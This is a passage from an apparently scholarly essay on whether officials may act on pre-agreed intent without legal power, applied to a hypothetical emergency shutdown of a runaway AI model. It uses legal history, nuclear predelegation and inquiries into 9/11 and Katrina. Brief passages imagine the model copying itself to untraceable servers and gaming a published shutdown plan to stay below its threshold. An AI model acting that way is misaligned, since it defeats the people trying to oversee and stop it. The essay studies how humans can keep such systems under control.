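Critics worry most that the model invites abuse. An earlier scheme, by the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, listed eleven conditions for a temporary "constitutional dictatorship". The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus points out in *The Constitution of Law* that these conditions do not constrain a dictator who can decide for himself whether he has met them. Gross's official is in a similar position, because she decides whether the emergency is grave enough and nobody checks her judgement until afterwards.

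Gross replies that most officials in an established democracy will be uneasy about breaking the law, will have to explain themselves, and cannot be sure that the public will ratify what they did. Gross's later essay *Extra legality and the ethic of political responsibility* treats this heavy burden on the official as the point of the model. A promise of immunity in advance would remove much of this burden.

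Dyzenhaus shares Gross's dislike of stretching the law until it permits anything. He describes a "grey hole" as a legal space with some constraints that are too weak to matter, and thinks it may be worse than open lawlessness because it makes the government's actions look legal. He finds "considerable theoretical interest" in Gross's model (*The compulsion of legality*, 2009) but believes that law can govern emergencies. For AI shutdowns, his view seems stronger, because a legislature may reasonably refuse to write rules for torture but can write one for a four-hour pause with prompt review.

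Gross's model also depends on officials being candid. Jefferson believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution, but he admitted this in a private letter. Gross mentions the letter and concedes that nothing in the model prevents an official from breaking the duty to disclose as well as the law. A duty officer could hardly hide a shutdown from the company he had cut off, but he could more easily hide that it was illegal by continuing to call his shutdown letter an order.

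Another objection is that ratification depends on popularity, and some of Gross's evidence supports this objection. About 80% of Americans rejected racial profiling before September 11. Afterwards, 60% supported it, when most of them did not expect to be its targets. A public that thinks this way might readily ratify a shutdown aimed at an unpopular AI company. Gross answers, quoting the judge Learned Hand, that no constitution can save liberty once people stop caring about it. That may be true in the long run, but courts can protect an unpopular party in the meantime, as a federal judge protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's blacklist in August 2026.

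The public may also judge the officer by the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the public ratifying his act is 90% if the alert is genuine and 20% if it is false. If there is a 30% chance that the alert is genuine, his chance of ratification is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. He would probably have to face the consequences alone, even if acting had been sensible. Gross also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's view that American society punishes unjustified lawbreaking by officials more heavily than it would punish the same conduct as bad policy. On this view, the officer would be punished more heavily for acting on a false alarm than if he had had the legal power to act.

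People harmed by the act may have to bear the loss themselves. Gross thinks ratification need not prevent them from being compensated, but the legislature decides whether they are.

### Captain Little's damages

The American case of *Little v. Barreme* (1804) shows how a court and a legislature can play separate roles when an official acts without legal power. In December 1799, during a naval conflict with France, Captain George Little's frigate captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship sailing from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St Thomas. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing *to* French ports. The navy had instructed captains to seize American ships sailing *to or from* those ports, including any that carried Danish papers as a disguise.

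Little seems to have done what his superiors wanted. They had asked for his "sound and an impartial judgment" as well as his obedience, much as officials would in a statement of intent. In his opinion, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press as *Little v. Bareme*, Chief Justice John Marshall even accepted that the government's version of the rule would have worked better than Congress's, which smugglers could easily evade. But the ship had been leaving a French port, so Little could not lawfully have seized it even if it had been American.

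Marshall admitted that he had first thought the orders should excuse Little from paying damages. His colleagues changed his mind, and the Court held that instructions could not legalize what would otherwise have been a plain trespass. Little had to pay the ship's owner. In January 1807, seven years after the capture, Congress reimbursed him for the damages, interest and charges.

This was a slow but good outcome. The owner had a right to damages, the captain did not bear the final cost, and nobody had to pretend that the seizure was legal. Gross uses the case to show the risk an official takes, since Congress might have refused to reimburse him. But *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) found that Congress reimbursed officers fairly routinely before the Civil War. An officer who knew this had less reason to fear acting illegally than Gross's argument requires. The practice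 seems better as a way to share costs fairly than as a deterrent.

Other American officials waited very different lengths of time for Congress to act. President Abraham Lincoln told Congress on 4 July 1861 that he had taken military measures "whether strictly legal or not", and Congress ratified those concerning the army and militia about a month later. A judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 in 1815 for defying a court during the defence of New Orleans, and Congress repaid him 29 years later.

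### Indemnity Acts

British lawyers call the equivalent statute an Indemnity Act. In the classic account, *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), A. V. Dicey explained that such an Act either makes past illegal conduct legal or frees the people responsible from liability. For about a century from 1727, Parliament passed one almost every year to protect Protestant dissenters who had taken public office without meeting the religious test.

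Dicey thought that Indemnity Acts helped to preserve the rule of law, even though they retroactively made illegal acts legal. Officials who broke the law in a crisis remained liable until Parliament publicly released them, and they could not be sure that it would. If people suspected serious abuse, Parliament might refuse or draft the Act narrowly. His example was an Act of 1801 protecting officials who had arrested suspected traitors since 1793. In his view, it covered irregular arrests but would not have protected an official who treated a prisoner with reckless cruelty.

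This resembles Gross's model, but in Britain the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so the duty officer's chance of getting an Indemnity Act would depend heavily on whether ministers wanted to defend him. The minister who signed his statement of intent might defend him out of loyalty, or she might say she had never meant him to issue an illegal order.

Parliament can also deny compensation to those harmed by emergency action. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 1964 that the destruction had been lawful but that the government owed compensation. Parliament retrospectively cancelled the right to that compensation in the War Damage Act 1965. An AI company that won damages for a mistaken shutdown might worry that Parliament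 would do the same again.

### Parliament's attempts to reverse *Adams*

Later approval can be difficult even when nearly every politician wants to give it. After the Supreme Court held in *Adams* that a detention order was invalid because a junior minister had made it, Parliament tried to validate that order and others like it. Both Houses accepted sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 without a formal vote. The sections treated the orders as always having been valid and blocked compensation claims based on their invalidity, but did not restore Gerry Adams's convictions.

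In February 2024 the High Court in Northern Ireland declared the two sections incompatible with human rights. Patrick Fitzsimmons, another former detainee, had relied on *Adams* to appeal against his conviction for trying to escape, and the Act then blocked his claim for compensation. The court held that Parliament had interfered with his rights to a fair trial and to property by changing the law retrospectively, during legal proceedings, without adequate justification. Such a declaration leaves a statute in force but puts pressure on the government to change it.

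Ekins and Laws (2025), in *Misjudging Parliament’s reversal of the Supreme Court’s judgment in R v Adams*, think the court was wrong. They argue that Parliament was restoring the law as people had understood it for decades, and that no detainee had relied on the Supreme Court's reading to his detriment. They also stress that the sections took effect before any court had heard a compensation claim. Ekins and Laws had campaigned for this legislation since 2020, so they are not neutral. Their point about reliance is good, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the state had changed the rules of a dispute in which it was the defendant.

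A new Labour government abandoned the appeal in July 2024 and in December proposed an order repealing both sections. It then faced questions in Parliament about whether it would have to compensate Adams. According to Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles*, Hilary Benn, then Northern Ireland Secretary, later told MPs that revising the order had taken until October 2025 because ministers were looking for another way to achieve the sections' purpose.

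The government responded with clauses 89 and 90 of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill. According to its statement to the UK Parliament in November 2025, the clauses would treat a junior minister's order as the Secretary of State's own, and would apply as if they had always been law. This would deny compensation to Adams, who had applied for it. The government believes the clauses respect human rights, but their retrospective effect would give a former detainee an obvious reason to challenge them.

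The Supreme Court's *Dillon* judgment of 7 May 2026 did not resolve this point, because the government had already dropped its appeal on it. Solicitors Journal's *Dillon and others v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* explains that the court ruled on other parts of the 2023 Act, finding for the government on how far post-Brexit arrangements protect rights in Northern Ireland and on whether a new commission could properly investigate deaths from the conflict. A week later, the government told MPs that it still needed the custody-order clauses to put the Carltona principle "beyond doubt" (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

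In late 2026 Parliament was still trying to settle the validity of an order that a minister had signed 53 years earlier. By September the separate order repealing the 2023 sections still awaited final approval. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that ministers had called the repeal urgent and then moved slowly, according to UK Parliament's *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support* (2026). MPs passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). It cleared its second reading in the House of Lords, a debate on its general principles, at the start of December, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

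The duty officer would be asking for more than this, because he would be claiming a power that nobody had, whereas in *Adams* the power existed but the wrong minister had used it. His one advantage would be that Parliament could act within weeks, before anyone had sued. Parliament could also follow Congress's example and pay the officer's damages instead of cancelling the company's claim. That would avoid most of the human rights problem, at taxpayers' expense.

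### Whether a statement of intent helps

A signed statement of intent is useful evidence of good faith. An officer who acted on one is harder to accuse of pursuing a private grudge against the company, and if he followed its guidance to prefer reversible steps, it also helps show that he tried to act proportionately. But good faith is not enough to establish necessity, and Captain Little had to pay damages despite his. Good faith probably matters more to a legislature deciding whether to protect an official.

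*Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* (Ekins and Laws, 2025) proposed a rule that might make such a statement more useful in court. The rule would deny compensation for a decision made by the wrong person if the minister would have decided the same way. A signed statement would be good evidence of what she would have decided. But it would not help this officer, because the minister had no power to issue the order either.

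The statement may also weaken a plea of necessity. Locke defended prerogative partly because lawmakers cannot foresee every danger, but a minister who signs a statement about runaway models has foreseen this one and could have asked Parliament for a power to deal with it. Niccolò Machiavelli, whose words open the chapter *The Ethics of Emergency*, thought a well-ordered republic should have a legal remedy ready for every emergency.

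The objection is stronger if the legislature has considered such a power and decided against it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Several justices stressed that Congress had rejected a similar seizure power five years earlier. British ministers rejected an AI shutdown power in September 2026, so a court would be wary if their department later claimed to have one on grounds of necessity.

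It would be harsh to hold this against the duty officer, who cannot introduce a bill. A 1985 English case, *Rigby v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire*, suggests how a court might treat the department. Police had fired a gas canister into a shop to drive out an armed man, and the shop burned down. The judge thought necessity could excuse deliberate damage only if the police's own negligence had not contributed to the need for it. He found them negligent for firing the canister without firefighting equipment at hand, but not for their earlier decision not to buy a safer device, which he regarded as a policy choice. A court would probably regard a decision not to seek legislation the same way. Foresight alone therefore seems unlikely to make the department liable, but it makes it harder for ministers to claim that events surprised them.

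Gross's requirement that officials disclose their actions to the public afterwards raises a further problem when an officer gives an order he has no legal power to give. If he tells the night manager that he lacks the power, he is really making a request. If he pretends to have it and admits the truth the next morning, he may satisfy Gross, but he has still denied the manager an informed choice. Other providers may then hesitate over the next genuine order.

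The duty officer in the test case should not issue the purported order. He would probably fail to establish necessity on a 30% alert before a request had been tried, and his signed statement would not change that. If he issued the order anyway, he should admit at once that he had no power to do so, and he should not count on Parliament to rescue him.

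## Whether advance agreement makes a decision politically legitimate

Suppose Parliament gave the minister a power to shut down AI systems, and she validly delegated it to the duty officer. His order to the cloud provider would then be lawful. But a hospital that lost its software at 03:00 could still ask why it should accept the decision, when it had never heard of the officer or seen the document he was following.

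Political scientists often approach such questions by asking where a decision's legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf identified two sources in his work on the European Union, and Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput to his input and output:

- Input legitimacy depends on who authorized the decision, and above all on whether citizens had a say through elections and public debate.
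- Throughput legitimacy depends on how officials made the decision, including whether they were competent, open, willing to consult and answerable for it.
- Output legitimacy depends on what the decision achieved for the public.

Schmidt (2019) explains in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that legality is only one ingredient of throughput legitimacy, alongside others such as trust and fairness. A lawful shutdown could therefore lack input, throughput and output legitimacy. Parliament might have granted the power years earlier with foreign hackers in mind, the officer might consult nobody, and the alert might be false.

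Schmidt argues that a good result can make up for a lack of public participation (input), and vice versa, but that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure can spoil both. In 1999, for example, the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured achievements such as its work on enlarging the EU. Schmidt's argument is compatible with the fact that people often accept a bad result from a fair procedure, because they may have agreed to the procedure in advance, which is a kind of input. A losing team that accepts a referee's honest mistake, for example, agreed to the rules and to having a referee before the match.

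An officer who acts on a 30% alert will usually have no good result to point to. If Schmidt is right, careful procedure alone will not make up for that, so the officer has to rely on what somebody agreed beforehand.

### The argument from advance agreement

The case for relying on it has four premises:

1. A body entitled to decide agreed the purpose.
2. The purpose was specific enough to guide the act.
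3. The person who acted was a proper agent of that body.
4. Those affected can contest the act and get it reversed.

If all four are true, the argument runs, the act inherits the legitimacy of the body that agreed the purpose.

The political theorist Nomi Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, gives this argument some support. She argues, against a view she associates with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, that ordinary norms still apply in an emergency. In her view, rights keep their force, leaders answer to the same standards, and any justification for emergency powers comes from principles that already operate in normal times. Governments restrict rights for the sake of order every day, for instance through criminal law. In an emergency, urgency and scale change the balance between order and rights.

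Lazar also compares people who hold public office to an agent sent to do business with "a mandate and a set of limitations". The agent has to interpret the mandate, and judgement is a core part of the job. This is much like acting on pre-agreed intent, which suggests that the duty officer's use of judgement does not by itself make his act illegitimate. But Lazar is mainly thinking of political leaders, whose offices carry public duties. An engineer or a junior official has to show that somebody with a proper mandate sent them.

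### Whether a company can give a mandate

Nobody elected the AI company's chief executive. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* that private actors who take over public functions impose their will on others unilaterally, whereas officials with the right ethos can decide legitimately within the right institutions. This account of her argument comes from *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of the book. OpenAI conceded much of the point in June 2026, when it wrote in its blueprint for federal law that governments and "not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules for AI. Khan (2026) reproduces the blueprint with comments in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

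The objection is weak against stopping an internal run, because a company needs no public mandate to stop doing something on its own computers. If anything, the objection applies better to running the model, since nobody elected the chief executive to expose the public to that risk.

Customers are a harder case because they have consented only weakly, by accepting terms of service that probably allow some suspensions. A patient whose hospital depends on the model has not consented at all. The chief executive's mandate therefore weakens as the engineer's act affects people further from the company, and her signature cannot strengthen it.

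The minister seems better placed because she belongs to an elected government, but the same review argues that policymaking by officials faces difficulties similar to those Cordelli finds in privatization. A statement that a minister signs privately is not a decision by Parliament, and voters may never learn of it. The British government publicly rejected an AI shutdown power in September 2026, so an officer who claimed a democratic mandate for a shutdown would have to explain why a minister's private statement should count for more than that public refusal.

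A vote in the legislature would make advance agreement more legitimate, but how much more depends on how carefully legislators consider it. Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, says of OpenAI's blueprint that governments would miss the spirit of democratic choice if they merely ratified companies' proposals. If a legislature lacked the expertise to question a statement of intent drafted by the AI industry, its approval would add little legitimacy.

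### How specific the purpose has to be

A vague purpose lets whoever interprets it make policy. *Democracy, Liberalism, and Discretion* (2020) describes the discretion of the modern administrative state as power that neither courts nor voters can call to account. Henry Richardson calls the danger "bureaucratic domination", which is how political theorists usually see officials' discretion, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018). In the test case, "contain such a model" could mean pausing one run or cutting off every customer in the country. Whoever chooses between these decides how much disruption the public should bear to reduce a risk, which is ordinarily a question for politicians.

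This problem is worse in AI policy because its terms are unsettled. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Similarly, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

Lazar answers that no definition of an emergency can remove every doubtful case, just as no definition of love or liberty could. People can still recognize emergencies by their urgency and scale, and institutional designers should favour extra caution in especially ambiguous cases. This is sensible advice about when to act, but it gives the officer less help in deciding what to do.

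President Dwight Eisenhower faced both questions over a far more dangerous act, giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which historians call predelegation. In April 1956 he authorized air-defence commanders to fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft without asking him. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons when they could not reach him.

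The drafting took more than two years. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower's adviser Gordon Gray admitted that an earlier version had been "too broad". Eisenhower tested the new version against examples, asking whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land if a submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want to turn into a major attack. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the document set out only principles, and that each commander would get separate instructions for the President to approve.

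Officials kept revising the general document until May 1960. The revised version listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a large assault on major American forces abroad, and excluded minor clashes (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Officials also used the document to write separate instructions for each commander. The minister in the test case has signed a statement with no such list, and nobody has turned it into detailed instructions for the duty officer.

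Precise advance instructions can also do harm. Until October 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), which draws on the record of a White House meeting, shows that the orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing them. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

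The old orders specified the response in detail when they needed to specify its limits. A statement of intent for an AI emergency should say how long a shutdown may last, whose services it may not affect and what evidence it requires, and should let the officer do less than the maximum. Such a statement would be less clear than an instruction to cut off every copy of the model, but much better.

### Whose values fill the gaps

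Even a well-drafted statement leaves gaps, and the person on duty may fill them with personal convictions. Heath (2020), in *The Machinery of Government*, considers what should guide public servants who make policy at a distance from voters, such as central bankers. According to Verret-Hamelin (2021), in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, Heath argues that officials' discretion can be legitimate provided that it protects the founding principles of liberalism.

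This gives the duty officer a public standard to apply instead of his private conscience. It would rule out ordering a shutdown because he disliked the company. It would not settle the hard cases, because liberal principles favour both protecting people from grave harm and not interfering with their property and services without good reason. Two officers who accepted Heath's standard could sincerely disagree about a 30% alert.

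The political theorist Bernardo Zacka gives a reason to expect such disagreements to depend on people's jobs. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he worked as a receptionist in an urban antipoverty agency to study how frontline staff use their discretion. He found that they cope with conflicting values by narrowing their role until they can live up to it (Zacka 2018). He studied daily encounters with the public, and emergencies may work differently. Still, an engineer who has spent years hunting intruders may come to see her job as stopping threats, while a colleague who looks after hospital customers may see his as keeping them running. Both could interpret "prefer reversible steps" in good faith and reach opposite decisions, so whoever decides who is on duty would partly determine the policy.

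Superiors can reduce this problem by talking to the people they are relying on. Eisenhower wanted the Pentagon's deputy secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of their instructions. Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reports that General Lauris Norstad, the former NATO commander, later told a friend that there had always been a "complete meeting of the minds" with the President about what to do in an emergency. His confidence is weak evidence that they agreed, since someone who had misunderstood the President might have felt equally sure.

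Further down the chain of command, the understanding may have been poorer. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, notes that Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority to lower levels without his specific approval. Yet Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command for the government, recalled meeting a major at Kunsan in South Korea in 1960 who "felt he could order these planes into action". The major had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, with targets in Russia and China. The claim, which appears in a press report reproduced by Papers Past, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, rests on one man's memory. But the failure is plausible, because a belief that superiors would approve can spread to people whom those superiors never meant to trust.

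Governments and AI companies could easily test for this by giving everyone on the rota the same written alert and statement of intent, and asking each of them separately what they would do. If half would shut the service down and half would not, the statement is not really guiding their decisions, which casts doubt on both the second and third premises.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A nuclear strike is the extreme case of an act that nobody can usefully contest afterwards. Eisenhower's officials still looked for ways to limit commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2020), in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 draft that confined commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the President immediately. Later instructions to the bomber force, in the U.S. State Department's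 *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, made the authority effective only until the commander could communicate with the President or his stand-in. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required commanders to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

The rules also varied with who would be harmed. McGeorge Bundy explained them to Johnson in September 1964 in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without calling the President if calling would take too long. They had to make every effort to reach him before retaliating on a larger scale, but a commander whose forces were under attack could stop trying if the effort endangered his command. Eisenhower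 had considered the use of nuclear weapons much less serious where they would hit only military forces.

The same reasoning supports letting an engineer stop internal runs on her own but requiring her to try to reach a second person before she cuts off customers.

Some of the harm from a cut-off would still be permanent, but waiting can be irreversible too. If the model spends the two hours copying itself to servers nobody can trace, the people it later harms will be unable to contest the decision to wait. It would be unreasonable to forbid every irreversible act while allowing any irreversible delay.

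The fourth premise is more defensible if it requires a remedy that works quickly enough to limit the harm. A hospital that can phone a staffed desk and get its service back in ten minutes has such a remedy. An apology and a hearing next month would not be enough. But the hospital can use the desk only if it knows the desk exists, which is hard to reconcile with a secret plan.

### What secrecy did to nuclear predelegation

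Eisenhower intended only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the contents to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Secrecy therefore kept the plan from people who had excellent reasons to object, including some allied governments on whose territory a nuclear war would have begun.

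The Eisenhower administration told some people about the plan. In 1957 it informed Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in writing that it was developing plans to let NATO's commander use nuclear weapons in certain contingencies, according to *Time*. That September, General Earle Partridge told a magazine that air-defence forces could use any weapon against hostile aircraft without asking Washington. Hardly anyone reacted until *The New York Times* repeated the story a year later and caused a stir. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) recounts that the Pentagon responded with more precise rules against discussing the subject.

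The government had openly announced the air-defence weapons, and they met little opposition. In 1956 a Pentagon official had argued that public understanding was very important because the weapons were to be widely deployed near civilians. But people who accepted nuclear rockets near their homes had not necessarily accepted that a general could fire them on his own authority.

The clearest political damage from secrecy came in the 1964 presidential election. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, argued that presidents should delegate authority over nuclear weapons to commanders. Johnson said in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled them. Six days later Bundy advised him that this was inaccurate and left him open "to the charge of deception". Bundy suggested admitting that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies", but Johnson never corrected the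 record.

Voters were thus choosing between two candidates who seemed to disagree about predelegation, although Johnson was already practising it. He won, but the election could hardly legitimize a policy he had denied having. Time magazine correctly reported the policy during the campaign, so Burr's date of the early 1980s for the first published reference is too late. But voters who read both the report and Johnson's denial had to decide which to believe.

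Officials' own doubts also stayed private. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes Bundy's warning to President Kennedy in January 1961 that a "subordinate commander" who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place. In January 1963 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the President should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later, McNamara recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were basically the same as Eisenhower's.

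Public debate might not have changed any of this, since many voters feared a Soviet surprise attack more than an overeager general. But secrecy can make a plan worse as well as less accountable. Debate would have given more people a chance to ask about accidents, and the orders that Rostow considered dangerous lasted until 1968.

The best defence of secrecy is that an enemy could exploit the details. For AI, the enemy might be the model itself, which could use a published plan to stay below the threshold for a shutdown. That is a good reason to keep detection methods and thresholds confidential, but it does not justify hiding that a duty officer may order a shutdown, how long it may last, and where people can complain. Bundy's advice in 1964 made roughly this distinction, and a government could follow it without giving a model useful information.

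### Three changes to the test case

The test case does not specify whether anyone has published the two statements of intent, whether a legislature has approved them or how long the pause would last. The length of the pause matters most. Lazar argues that time limits on emergency powers make sense because the longer a threat lasts, the more chance a government has to make properly considered rules. The same reasoning applies here on a much shorter timescale. If the pause lasts 30 days, the officer's superiors are out of reach for only the first two hours. Advance agreement might justify his decision about those two hours, but it gives him no reason to decide about the rest.

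A one-hour pause would end at 04:00, an hour before anyone senior could take over. The officer would have to renew it, though that would at least make him look at the evidence again. Pausing a model that helps to dispatch ambulances, even briefly, also needs a stronger justification than pausing a marketing tool for a month.

Who approved the intent also matters, and more so as the act affects more outsiders. Board approval is enough for an internal run but a poor basis for a decision that disrupts hospitals. A legislature's approval would give that decision input legitimacy that a board cannot supply. Even a legislature, though, could not sensibly approve a month-long shutdown on one officer's judgement when a minister could review it within hours.

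A legislature's approval loses much of its value if the policy is not published. The congressional committee that heard about predelegation in 1957 could not give the public's consent to something the public did not know about. For the company's customers, a published policy that only the board had approved may be more useful than a legislature's secret vote, because they could read it and then arrange a backup or choose another provider.

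The engineer in the test case can legitimately stop the company's own runs. She can also cut off customers for a few hours if the company warned them that this might happen and gave them a quick way to restore urgent services. A binding order from the duty officer would lack legitimacy as well as legal force, because only the minister has agreed to it, and her signature cannot replace a public decision to create the power.

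## How inquiries have judged officials who acted and officials who waited

An official who acts on pre-agreed intent may have to defend the decision to an inquiry a year later. No public inquiry has judged anyone for doing so in an AI emergency, so the nearest evidence comes from other disasters in which people had to decide before their superiors did. The attacks of September 11, 2001, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017 all led to public reports on such decisions. The investigators considered what officials knew, what authority they had, what they recorded and how things turned out. They were much less concerned about a lack of formal authority than a lawyer might expect.

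### Acting before headquarters decided

On the morning of September 11, an air traffic controller who wanted fighter jets to follow a hijacked airliner was supposed to tell a supervisor, and managers would then pass the request up to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command center, which would ask the office of the Secretary of Defense. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, called this procedure "unsuited in every respect" to what was about to happen. Staff told the Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that the last hijacking to involve both controllers and the military was in 1993.

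Controllers in Boston reported the hijacking of American Airlines Flight 11 up the chain as the rules required, but at 8:34 they also bypassed the procedure and began trying to reach the military directly. Just before 8:38 they got through to the Northeast Air Defense Sector, which guarded the region's airspace. Its battle commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked General Larry Arnold for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The fighters were in the air at 8:53, about six minutes after Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center. The controllers' direct call gave the military nine minutes' notice before the impact, more than it got for any other hijacked plane that day.

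Staff at the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia went further. At 9:25 they stopped all takeoffs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42 they learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and the Commission's account mentions no approval from his superiors. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

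The commissioners praised FAA staff for thinking "outside the box" and for carrying out the landing order "flawlessly". They did not discuss whether Sliney had the authority to give it.

The order may have achieved nothing. Three of the four hijacked aircraft had crashed before 9:42, the hijackers of the fourth were not taking instructions from controllers, and the Commission identified no fifth. The commissioners seem to have judged Sliney by what he knew at the time, that hijackers had seized several planes and might have seized more. This is encouraging for an engineer who pauses a model on a doubtful alert. But Sliney was responding to a real attack, so he never had to justify stranding thousands of passengers over a false alarm.

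Officials who acted without being asked after Hurricane Katrina were also judged favorably. The storm flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005. The federal government normally sends supplies when a state requests them, but its national plan had an annex for catastrophes, under which agencies would send help without waiting for a request. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, never invoked it. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House Select Committee's 2006 report, officials in the field began sending help anyway, each deciding separately, over several days.

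Craig Fugate, who ran emergency management in Florida, offered Mississippi whatever it needed and said the paperwork could follow. On 1 September he began buying water and ice for its coastal counties, although he was "not sure" that he had an official mission to do so, and planned to continue until somebody told him to stop. Bill Carwile, the senior federal coordinator in Mississippi, told him he was doing the right thing, promised to sort out the paperwork, and said that Mississippi's emergency director would agree. Carwile was relying on his knowledge of another official's wishes, as the duty officer would, but he also had authority to commit federal resources. The committee used the exchange to illustrate good emergency management, which it thought depended on experienced people, authority to spend without asking, and good working relationships.

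Coast Guard crews needed even less direction, because they could see people on roofs and pick them up without orders. They made their first rescue at about 3 p.m. on the day the storm hit, in 60-knot winds. Pilots had no air traffic control for the first three days, so those who had never flown together relied on their common training to keep out of each other's way. By 20 September the Coast Guard had rescued or evacuated 33,544 people.

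*A Failure of Initiative* calls these efforts heroic but criticizes what happened after the rescues. Crews did not record whom they had saved or where they had left them, and some of those people then went without food, water or shelter for long periods. Few of them would have preferred that crews wait until they had a system for keeping records. Still, people who act on their own initiative create work for others, who can do it only if somebody tells them what has happened. An engineer who cuts off a hospital without telling the support desk would make the same mistake.

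### The order that stopped short of the pilots

Shooting down an airliner is much harder to justify than ordering one to land, because nobody can undo it. Before September 11, officials understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order a shootdown.

Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorized fighters to engage an approaching aircraft. The aircraft was United Airlines Flight 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. Cheney told the Commission that he was relying on an earlier call with President George W. Bush, and Bush remembered such a conversation, but people taking notes beside Cheney had not recorded it. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard about it either and suggested that Cheney call the President to confirm. Cheney called at 10:18, and at 10:20 Bush told his press secretary,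 who was taking notes, that he had authorized a shootdown.

The commissioners believed the earlier call had taken place but said there was no documentary evidence for it. It mattered whose decision this was because the chain of command runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense and does not include the Vice President. Following Bolten's suggestion took two minutes and produced much better evidence than anyone's memory.

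The authorization reached the Northeast sector at 10:31, in an instant message from Arnold's staff, but it never reached the pilots. The sector's commander told the Commission that he did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers did not know how the pilots should proceed with it. Shortly after 10:10, an officer at the sector had told the fighters over Washington, which came from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, that they were not cleared to shoot. Their only orders were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the authorization.

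The sector's officers had explicit authorization from the top of government and did not use it. This could be called a serious failure of command, but pilots with fresh permission to fire might have made a terrible mistake. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to shoot. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. The commissioners described the officers' confusion without blaming them, and concluded that the morning's events did not discredit the sector's staff.

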